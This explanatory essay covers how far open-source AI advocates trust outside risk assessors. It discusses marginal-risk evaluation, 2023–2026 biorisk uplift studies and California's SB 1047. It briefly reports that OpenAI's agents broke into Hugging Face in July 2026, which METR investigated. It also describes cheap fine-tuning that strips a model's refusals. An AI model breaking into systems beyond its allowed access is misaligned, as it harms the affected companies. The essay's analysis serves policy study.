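# Open-source advocates and the trustworthiness of independent AI risk assessors

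## What an assessor would decide, and why its independence is doubted

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its weights, the trained parameters that determine how it responds to any input. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, and so are the best-known models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Developers usually keep the training data and code secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a review of the field by the maker of the Firefox browser, covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Closed laboratories such as Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models.

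Since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, people have disagreed about whether developers should publish the weights of very capable models. Some safety advocates propose a compromise in which developers may publish unless testing shows a dangerous capability. The candidates to run those tests are a handful of young institutions. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and changed its name again in autumn 2026. Nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and commercial auditors do similar work. Here, "assessor" means any body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's own tests. Open-source advocates (the developers, researchers, companies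 and campaigners who favour publishing weights) would have to accept an assessor's verdicts, and many of them doubt that it would be neutral.

### Why the test comes before release

A company that sells access to a model can cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once the weights are public. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies remain and users can pass them on. The developer also can't see what people do with the model on their own hardware. Further training, or fine-tuning, can remove the refusals that the developer built in. People do this routinely. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point to thousands of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face from which users have deliberately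 removed the safeguards.

So a mistaken release is permanent, while an assessor could seemingly reverse a mistaken refusal a month later. Open-source advocates tend to reject that asymmetry. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued early on, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), that licensing rules could also be impossible to undo, because they would leave full access to the most powerful models with a few companies that nobody could then dislodge.

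Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should hold some models back, at least at first. In *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), the AI researcher Sam Marks proposed a procedure based on a similar idea. He borrowed it from cryptographers, who tell the affected parties about a security hole and give them time to patch it before publishing. Testers would look for serious harms that the model makes newly possible. The developer would disclose the findings and work with whoever is exposed, such as laboratories that sell synthetic DNA without screening orders, until society could withstand everyone having the model. Once someone had certified that this had happened, the developer could release the weights.

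For a weak model, the procedure is just "evaluate, then open source", and Marks thought Llama 2, then Meta's newest model, would pass at once. If a model has a catastrophic ability and no defence is in sight, the procedure bans its release. Marks hoped both camps could accept it without first agreeing about the future, since each would get the policy it wanted if its forecast came true. He only about half endorsed the plan, mainly because he was not confident that evaluators could anticipate every new harm.

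Marks also openly left undecided who would carry out the procedure. Where it needs an actor, he put the options in brackets with question marks: the developer, the government, or a third party. He left similar blanks for who receives the disclosure and who issues the certificate. Two people who both accept the rule can therefore still disagree about every release, because their dispute is now about whether to trust the evaluator rather than about openness.

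### Measuring, judging, permitting

Filling those blanks means assigning three jobs. The first is to measure a capability, such as how many of a hundred attack tasks the model completes. The second is to judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable, given the benefits of open release. The third is to permit or forbid the release. Other fields often separate these jobs. For example, the chemist who measures lead in drinking water does not set the legal limit and has no power to shut down the waterworks.

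Open-weight developers have mostly done all three jobs themselves, and Petropoulos and colleagues object to this. By contrast, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that market access could depend on passing tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. Anthropic asked in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models.

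Someone can consistently trust an assessor to measure models but oppose giving it the power to decide which models are permitted. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, comes close to this view. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, he called for independent measurement of what the model really changes in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Three months later, in *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) warned against a government "right to review" new models. He expected reviews to take longer for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed companies have far more effective lobbyists.

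In 2023 Howard also objected to the power to grant permits, warning of "an undemocratic licensing board having the final say". He did not object to auditing itself, and he wanted advance safety checks for certain AI systems that someone plans to connect to sensitive infrastructure. He would regulate the use of models but not their development. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) he recast this distinction as one between release (handing over weights and code) and deployment (running a system that uses them). But a criminal with a downloaded model will not file for an audit. Howard's answer was to hold the person who does the harm liable and to tighten security at chemical laboratories and similar places where it would happen. This is a reasonable answer for harms that society can withstand once and then punish, but a much weaker one for an engineered pandemic.

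The jobs of assessing a model and deciding whether it can be released are also not fully separate. If a law forbids the release of any model that scores above a fixed number, whoever produces the score in effect makes the decision, whatever the law calls them. An advocate who is unworried by measurement today has reason to ask what legal consequences a legislature might attach to it later.

### One score, two verdicts

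Three terms are needed to explain why an assessor's job is harder than it looks. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, the internet and other tools. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training by testers to bring out the most a model can do.

In an invented case, an assessor recruits 300 volunteers with no hacking experience and asks each to break into a practice network. One hundred have only the internet, and 12 get in. Another hundred have the internet and an open model that has been on Hugging Face for a year, and 37 get in. The last hundred have the internet and the new model awaiting release, and 40 get in.

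The new model's score of 40 clearly fails an absolute standard such as "no release if more than 25 novices in 100 succeed". It passes a marginal standard, because it adds 3 points to what anyone can already download, and with groups of this size a difference of 3 points could easily be chance (the standard error is about 7). Assessors can therefore reach opposite verdicts without misreading the score. Even those who agree on the marginal standard can disagree about whether to compare the model with what is already downloadable or with the internet alone, over which the uplift is 28 points.

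The argument for the marginal standard is that withholding a new model protects almost nobody when a nearly equal one is already freely available. The objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten successive releases could each add 3 points and together raise novices' success rate from 37% to 67%, without any of them failing the standard. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos and colleagues make this objection to that release, calling the standard "a moving target".

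The measured uplift also depends on elicitation. Suppose the testers fine-tune the new model for hacking and 60 volunteers now get in, 23 points more than with the old model. If the old model were fine-tuned the same way, it might reach 58, leaving an uplift of only 2 points. Marks wanted evaluators to have at least every tool that users would have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed model, and he still worried that millions of users would find things a test team had missed. An assessor will pass dangerous models if it tries too little, and block harmless ones if it tries hard on the new model but not on the old one. Either error can be made in good faith and is hard to detect from the headline figure.

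Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for setting all this out. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness at Columbia University, summarises its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Work out how hard that added risk is to defend against.
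6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A capability score is used mainly in the fourth step. In February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. That finding is weak evidence about the risk from 2026 models, but the list of what a complete argument needs is less dated.

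### Four questions about independence

People who call an assessor "independent", or deny that it is, may have any of four things in mind.

One reason for doubt is where the testers worked before and where they hope to work next. Howard raised this concern in 2023 about *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that favoured licensing. He noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organizations funded by those companies' investors. The standard defence is that few people know how to test such models, so a body that excluded everyone with ties to a laboratory or to AI safety groups would struggle to hire. That may well be true, but the assessors would still have those ties.

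Howard's remark about investors already touches on money. An assessor that relies on closed laboratories for fees or free computing time depends on companies that gain when a free competitor disappears. Lambert makes this charge of "regulatory capture" against Anthropic's campaign on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. He has not shown that any assessor shares Anthropic's motive, but he would presumably want to know who pays the assessors.

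Another concern is whether outsiders can check an assessor's methods. Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training their models on the answers, but it also prevents critics from finding bad questions. Assessors can partly address this by being open about the limits of their work and how they did it. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it reported that some of the activity had gone unrecorded and that it had used AI agents to help examine the logs, according to Exame (2026). In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay looks to universities to build and study leading systems, because they can publish work for others to check.

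Open-source advocates most want to check an assessor's decisions to block a model, but these would be the hardest to check. The weights of a blocked model stay private, so no outsider can ever show that the decision was a mistake. If the assessor approves a model for open release, anyone can download the weights and rerun the test.

The last issue is control, meaning who can overrule the assessor or keep its findings from the public. A government institute answers to politicians, who have their own plans for open models. In August 2026 the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted American open-source AI adopted around the world (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). The same week, officials told companies that the government might extend its voluntary vetting scheme to open-weight models, which were then exempt (Mitchell,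 *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). An institute under such a government could face pressure to judge American open models leniently, Chinese ones harshly, or both.

An assessor can do well on one of these and badly on another. A publicly funded assessor is independent of the laboratories but answers to a minister, while a nonprofit may avoid government control but depend on the laboratories. How much each matters also depends on the job. If anyone can rerun a measurement, the motives of the person who first ran it don't matter much. No published method makes motives matter as little in a decision to forbid something, because the assessor must also weigh benefits against risks, and its sympathies affect how it does that.

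### How far open-source advocates would go

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, is at one end of the range of views. Exame reports that on 4 November 2026 he put his personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe close to zero. He said this four months after the break-in at his own company, so he had already seen an AI system do damage. His estimate also leaves room for lesser harms that an assessor might test for. In an interview for Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*, he argued that open inspection lets everyone examine and regulate the technology, whereas closed models oblige people to take a few laboratories at their word. On that view, the public acts as the assessor after a model is released.

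Others make no such estimate and ask for evidence. Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free!*, urges governments not to pass rules that stifle open-source development, and Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, objects to keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks. Kapoor and colleagues state the demand for evidence most precisely. Their co-authors include people from Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla AI, the Open Source Initiative and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, though all of them wrote in a personal capacity. EleutherAI appears to have issued no separate statement on outside assessors. In the introduction to Mozilla's 2026 review, its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises builders of open models in New Zealand, East Africa and Switzerland because none of them asked permission. His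 praise is hard to reconcile with support for a permitting body, although he does not discuss one. Companies have also joined in through a July letter defending open weights, for which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories.

Lambert goes further towards a threshold than most. He wrote in April 2026 that cyberattack might turn out to be a red line, beyond which releasing open weights becomes "morally grey". He found this danger far more tangible than the biological risks people had feared from GPT-4. If open models keep pace and defences stay weak, he would consider monitoring, and if necessary regulating, particular capabilities in narrow domains, but he opposes any general ban. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, which he wrote with Xu in June, concedes that open models near the frontier are "worth monitoring" for security. *Some thoughts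 on open-source AI*, a July 2024 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a different safeguard against the assessor. If open models were about to catch up with closed ones, it would require a fixed period for defenders to prepare before release, since an open-ended process could sink into "red tape and special interests".

Cost is an objection to all these positions, and readers of Marks's proposal raised it at once. Showing that a release is safe might take paperwork and lawyers, which Meta can afford but a small team cannot. Thousands of people publish modified versions of existing models, and no assessor could examine them all. One reader added that nobody would have much incentive to issue the certificate, so releases might stall by default. Another asked whether that wasn't the point, which is what open-source advocates suspect. Marks replied that the duty should fall only on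 foundation models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This answers most of the objection, since a student who adapts a published model would be exempt, but university and nonprofit projects above the threshold would still bear the cost. Similarly, Delangue has called it fair for the US government to seek more transparency about Anthropic's Mythos, but has warned against extending such constraints to startups and academia.

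The number of advocates who hold each of these views is unknown, and no published survey appears to measure how much they trust UK AISI, CAISI or METR. In a poll of about 1,400 developers included in Mozilla's review, 26 percent said security, privacy or compliance hindered their use of open models, and 18 percent named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing models. These answers don't show whose evaluations the developers would believe.

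## The 2023 studies of open models and biological weapons

Much of this distrust goes back to autumn 2023. That October, a group of biosecurity researchers published an experiment on Meta's Llama 2 and concluded that releasing the weights of stronger models would give many more people access to pandemic viruses. The experiment had no control group. By early November, a blogger who writes as 1a3orn had argued on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the research people cited when they called for limits on open models had the same flaw. 1a3orn added that one foundation had paid for most of that research.

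### Seventeen participants and two versions of Llama 2

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, mostly from MIT and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, recruited 17 people around Boston through professional networks for *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a terrorist who wanted to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus and was completely open about his intentions. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants.

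The participants questioned two models side by side. One was Meta's original release of Llama-2-70B, which was the largest language model with public weights at the time. The other was a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned to stop refusing and the researchers had trained further on virology papers. Participants had one to three hours and could also search the web.

The instruction to be openly malicious was meant to make requests obvious enough for even Llama 2's patchy safeguards to catch. The model's refusals could then stand in for those of a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the altered copy could stand in for that future model after someone had removed its safeguards.

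Meta's version almost always refused, and the altered version nearly always tried to help. The researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information someone would need. No participant collected all of it, though one came very close. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked the altered model about it and found that it could answer. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. Removing the refusals cost about $200, while the researchers estimated that training a model of that size would cost $3 million to $6 million.

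This is decent evidence that safeguards on a published model don't last, though it was not very surprising, since uncensored versions of a smaller Llama 2 had appeared within two days of its release. But the experiment compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't, and every participant had both models and the web. Without a group that had only the web, there is no way to tell how much either model added. Participants might have found just as many items on the checklist with a search engine alone, which would mean the models provided no uplift.

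Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection in the paper. They argued that a model makes it quicker and easier for someone to work out whether an idea is feasible, and that this affects what people attempt. They weren't claiming that the information was otherwise unobtainable. Their argument is plausible, but measuring how much quicker and easier would take a control group. They also granted that existing models had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but they were sure that future models would, "no matter how robustly safeguarded".

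They proposed compulsory insurance. Developers who released weights, or failed to protect them, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set size, whoever caused it. Insurers would charge more to cover models with greater biological ability and would base premiums on outside evaluators' findings, so developers would hire the best evaluators to bring their premiums down.

### Following the footnotes

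*Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) examines a different paper, in which Seger and colleagues argued for holding some models back. 1a3orn followed every citation in that paper about biological risk, looking for evidence on two claims. The first, which 1a3orn calls the principle of substitution, is that a model provides information people could not easily get from the internet, a textbook or a video. The second, the blocker principle, is that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in materials, equipment or practice, a perfectly informative model removes only the remaining 0.1%.

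The demand for evidence on both points is reasonable, but the arithmetic in the last step is doubtful because it assumes that difficulties add up, when the chances of overcoming them may instead multiply. Suppose a plotter has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the knowledge right and a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing everything else. A model that raises the first chance to 2 in 10 doubles the overall chance, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The result is still tiny, and whether the doubling matters depends on how many people try and how many would die.

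The citations were also weak evidence. Some were to company statements. Anthropic had reported that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning its models, and that models without safeguards could probably help a malicious user work faster than with the internet alone. It called the effect small but growing and published none of the underlying data. 1a3orn considered this some evidence, but not enough to base a law on. Another citation was to an overview essay whose author called the risks "still largely speculative" and left open whether chatbots teach such subjects better than search engines do.

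That left one experiment, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Soice and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Llama 2 study. Students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. This experiment also had no comparison group with only a search engine, and according to 1a3orn, the paper never discussed how much the students could have found with one. Seger and colleagues cited the paper twice, and 1a3orn found it cited in at least three other documents on AI risk.

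The Llama 2 study came out while 1a3orn was still writing, and 1a3orn added it as an extra example. 1a3orn rewrote the study's defence about ease and feasibility, replacing language models with Google search. The rewritten paragraph read just as well, but few people would conclude from it that governments should ban search engines.

Critics of the first version complained that the researchers had trained a model on public virology papers and then counted what it learned from them against the model. In the revised version of 1 November, Gopal and colleagues state that this training made no appreciable difference to the model's accuracy or abilities. They report no experiment comparing the model with and without the training, and 1a3orn thought they had made the change to escape criticism. 1a3orn also pointed out that the new statement, if true, was good news for open release, because a developer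 could leave virology out of the training data and nobody could easily put it back.

### Whether the complaint about controls holds up

Two co-authors of the criticized papers largely conceded the objections. A co-author of the Llama 2 study, speaking only for themselves, replied under *Propaganda or Science* that a Google control would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons". This co-author also agreed that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. A co-author of the Seger paper accepted the criticism of the biological literature it cited and of how strongly it had made its case.

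The same reply from the Llama 2 team contained an admission that probably harms trust more than the missing control group does. 1a3orn had said that if the real argument was about future models, the experiment was irrelevant. The reply's author called this "not an unreasonable criticism" and explained that the point about helping non-experts is often less clear to a policy audience without a demonstration. A demonstration isn't dishonest, but an open-source advocate who is asked to accept an assessor's measurements will want to be sure that they don't just illustrate what the assessor already believes.

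1a3orn went further and claimed that this research could not have produced the answer that open models are fine. That is a slight exaggeration, because the result would have been reassuring if the altered Llama 2 had given only useless answers. But once it gave useful ones, no outcome could have separated the model's contribution from the web's.

The defenders had a stronger argument about the future. Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. The Llama 2 author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have roughly no effect on drug research within three to ten years, and if not, why weapons should be different. One commenter who favours open source agreed that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was a losing argument in the long run, but noted that paper and electric light are useful for making them too. Evidence that models help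 more with weapons than with things in general would change this commenter's mind.

1a3orn answered the dual-use argument by pointing out that a terrorist can ask any commercial chatbot whether a laboratory procedure has worked, just as a student can, because most such questions sound innocent. If the danger lies in ordinary tutoring, closing the weights removes little of it. This is a fair reply to the claim that tutoring is the main danger, but it applies less to overtly dangerous requests, which only the provider of a closed model can refuse.

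Several readers thought 1a3orn had attacked proposals that nobody had made. Seger and colleagues had not asked for a ban on existing open models, and in a footnote they disclaimed any prediction about the next generation. The Llama 2 researchers had asked for liability and insurance, not criminal penalties simply for publishing weights. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction between current and future models, but quoted another passage in which Seger and colleagues call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. 1a3orn also predicted that the same insurance requirement in 1995 would have stopped 99.9% of open-source software from being released. Someone who gives a model away earns no revenue to cover the premium, so for many developers a policy they couldn't afford would be little different from a ban.

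The two camps disagreed partly because they were talking about different models. One commenter complained that open-source advocates always mistake warnings about future systems for claims about today's chatbots. Another replied that safety researchers themselves switch between the two, and that nobody could tell which future systems the researchers would allow people to release.

In the same exchange, a SecureBio employee wrote that people in biosecurity often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, and that their views make more sense once one knows this. The employee conceded that someone can misread secret evidence and never find out. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information must be beyond reproach in its reasoning, funding and bias, and should invite people who disagree with it to work jointly on the question, and pay them. This is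 more specific than what most open-source advocates have asked of assessors, and an institute could do it without publishing anything dangerous.

### Whether the complaint about money holds up

The other half of the essay concerns Open Philanthropy, a large foundation associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. 1a3orn lists about $11 million in grants from the foundation to organisations and people in the chain of citations: about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $5 million to the centre that published the Seger paper, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, $500,000 to the think tank Helena and $77,000 to the author of the overview essay. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge the foundation's funding in their own paper.

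1a3orn offers two explanations. The foundation may have wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and the experiments it paid for happened to lack controls. Or it may have "got what they paid for", meaning citations to support a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn allows that the truth could lie in between.

The grants can't show that any result is wrong. The Llama 2 study lacked a control group, which readers can see without knowing who funded it. Funding might explain a pattern in which questions researchers ask and which answers other people cite. Establishing that would require comparing funded with unfunded work on the same question, or finding evidence that the funder influenced the research, and 1a3orn did neither. The sample consisted of sources that one paper had cited in support of restrictions, and such sources would probably favor restrictions regardless of who funded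 them.

Commenters offered some evidence against the more sinister explanation. 1a3orn had praised a neglected paper arguing that product development is a far greater obstacle to a biological weapon than basic knowledge is. Its author worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Open Philanthropy also funded. An employee of another organisation that Open Philanthropy funded wrote that they could recall the foundation asking for specific work only once in a year and a half, on an unrelated project.

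A milder version of the charge could still be true. A foundation doesn't need to tell anyone what to find if it funds people who already share its worries, and those people can truthfully report that nobody told them. The evidence from 2023 is compatible with this but doesn't test it.

### Better experiments and a government verdict, 2024

The next round of evidence is also dated, since it concerns chatbots from 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared teams that planned a biological attack using only the internet with teams that also had a chatbot, a comparison the earlier studies had left out. The chatbots made no measurable difference to the operational risk of the plans. The study was done at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for government.

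RAND did not let any of the teams use printed books or the dark web. The chatbots had very likely learned from textbooks. If so, this rule favoured the teams with chatbots, which makes the null result a little more impressive. But the chatbots still had their safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about models whose safeguards have been removed, which were the subject of the Llama 2 study.

Matthew Walsh, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2024, warned against treating the finding as conclusive, noting that RAND had recruited only 15 groups of three people. A modest uplift would have gone unnoticed because, however the 15 groups were divided in two, the two sets of plans would have had to differ on average by at least about one standard deviation to reach conventional statistical significance. One standard deviation is roughly the gap in height between an average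 man and a man taller than five in six others.

The study is relevant to the argument about money. A reader of 1a3orn's essay had described the forthcoming RAND report as associated with effective altruism. If that is right, a study from the network under suspicion compared models with the internet and found no difference. That is hard to reconcile with 1a3orn's charge that the foundation was funding research "always going to give the same result".

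In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned the complaint about controls into a general standard, the six-step framework for marginal risk. The Llama 2 study does well on the first step because it specifies a threat in detail. It partly addresses the fifth, how hard the added risk is to defend against, by documenting how cheaply anyone can remove a safeguard. It does not measure the fourth, the marginal risk itself. The framework came from respectable academics, and it let open-source advocates make 1a3orn's methodological point without also having to defend the accusations about funding.

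An executive order of October 2023 called for a US government report on the risks and benefits of open models, and some open-source advocates expected it to prepare the ground for a ban. One reader of 1a3orn's essay thought it quite possible that open models more capable than GPT-4 would be illegal within two years because of biological risk, but no such ban followed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, delivered the report in July 2024. The agency declined to recommend restrictions on publishing weights, a position many advocates could welcome. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

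NTIA's report is evidence against the idea that any government body asked to assess open models will find a reason to close them. It is a weaker precedent for a testing institute, because NTIA reviewed other people's evidence and didn't test any models itself. NTIA was also assessing the models of its day, so its conclusions can't carry over to those of 2026.

RAND later published the opposite view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models then in use did add to the danger, and they called for better benchmarks of how well a model can guide someone through the essential steps. Their paper offered expert opinion and did not repeat the experiment, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does show that readers can't tell which side a report will take from RAND's name alone.

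### The 2026 laboratory trial

All of these studies measured what people could find out or plan, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could do in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in summer 2025 to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen for safety. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

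Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, and the researchers had preregistered completion of all three as their main measure. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish with the internet and 40.4% with AI, far more than did. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need roughly 340 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

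Other results tended to favour the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On growing cells, the task where most people succeeded, 68.8% of the AI group passed, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models, while the other group grew more confident that the models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

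Because the main measure was so uninformative, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could lower the chance or raise it. If 100 novices in 1,000 would complete a task with the internet alone, about 142 would complete it with AI, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 262. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one, although it uses much more of the data.

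### Why both sides can cite the same interval

An open-source advocate can point out that the interval contains 1, the value for no effect, and that the registered comparison showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The interval also excludes a tripling. Before the trial, people who worried about biological risk had relied on benchmarks in which models outscored experts, but those scores poorly predicted what a beginner can do in a laboratory.

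Someone who favours restrictions can reply that the statistical model puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. If the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which nearly reproduces that figure, a rough calculation gives about a 40% chance that the multiplier exceeds 1.5 and about a 13% chance that it exceeds 2. For a weapon that could kill millions, a 13% chance of doubling the number of capable people is not reassuring.

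The two sides disagree about what must be proved before a release, and the verdict changes with the rule:

| Rule | Verdict on an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 |
|---|---|
| Block only if the trial shows some uplift | Release, because 1 is inside the interval |
| Release only if the trial rules out a doubling | Block, because 2 is inside the interval |
| Release only if the trial rules out a tripling | Release, because 3 is outside the interval |

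If an assessor chose its rule after seeing the data, either side would have good grounds for suspicion.

Both camps also go beyond the trial's evidence when they apply it to open-weight models, because Hong and colleagues tested only closed models. Switching off the safety classifiers made those models somewhat more like an open model without safeguards. But nobody fine-tuned them for the work, as a determined attacker might with downloaded weights, and the researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also did not measure the marginal risk of a new open model over older ones, since no group used an older open model.

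The models are also out of date. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, open models caught up with those in the trial around the start of 2026 and have since passed them. No later randomised laboratory trial, with closed or open models, appears to have been published.

### Who paid for the trial, and who helped

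1a3orn's other question, about funders and connections, can be answered more fully for this study than it could in 2023. The money came from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading closed laboratories. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that they consulted the funders on the design but that the funders had no authority over it.

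The closed laboratories that funded the trial had conflicting interests in its result. An alarming finding might have helped them against free competitors, but the trial tested their own models, and evidence that those models help novices make viruses would have been awkward for the companies selling them. The published result does not serve either interest particularly well.

The personal connections are closer. Anjali Gopal, the first author of the Llama 2 study, appears in the 2026 trial's acknowledgements among the Anthropic staff who helped with design and operations. Lennart Justen, who shared first authorship of that study, sat on the three-member committee that decided which of the trial's participants had attended enough to be included in a secondary analysis. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, works at METR. Dismissing the 2023 work because of who did it would mean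 also dismissing the 2026 trial, which is the best evidence so far that models give beginners only modest help.

The two used different methods. The trial had a control group and a main measure fixed in advance. An independent statistician did the random assignment, the committee did not know who was in which group, and the analysis code is public. These precautions limit how much a biased researcher can affect the result, but they can't prevent bias in the choice of question. No trial of comparable size has tested how much open models speed up vaccine research or other defences, which a decision about release would also have to consider.

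### Tools and agents

Concern has meanwhile shifted from chatbots that explain laboratory work to AI agents that run specialised biological design software. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to send biological questions to these agents, which will run the software and explain its output in ordinary language. The software normally takes an expert to operate, and RAND has considered whether agents built on language models would let non-experts use it.

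Most of these tools are already open source and have no safeguards, so withholding a language model's weights would not make the tools unavailable. Withholding the weights would matter only if the agent is what a novice lacks, and an assessor would have to test the agent and the tools together to find out.

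## State laws that create outside assessors

The researchers who ran the biology studies had no official role, and developers could ignore their findings. A state law can give outside assessors an official role by requiring developers to hire them or by defining who is qualified. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, California and Illinois enacted narrower laws. Neither the bill nor the later laws would let an outside assessor block a release, so none of them would establish the compromise in which a model's weights stay private if it fails a test.

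### From a division to a board

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The developer first decided whether it was, and the state's Attorney General could challenge that decision in court.

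The earliest drafts gave oversight to a Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology. The draft of 3 July 2024, in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Division would have reviewed the certificates of compliance that developers signed each year under penalty of perjury, issued standards, charged fees and advised the Attorney General on violations. It could also have changed the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law.

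The governor would have appointed three Board members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, all subject to confirmation by the state Senate. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed one more. The Division would also have had to consult an advisory committee on open-source AI, although much of that committee's work would have concerned models too weak for the bill to cover.

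The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the Division and enlarged the Board to nine members. The governor would still have appointed the open-source and industry members, along with experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of its choice. In this version, the Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations, including any new computing thresholds, subject to the Board's approval.

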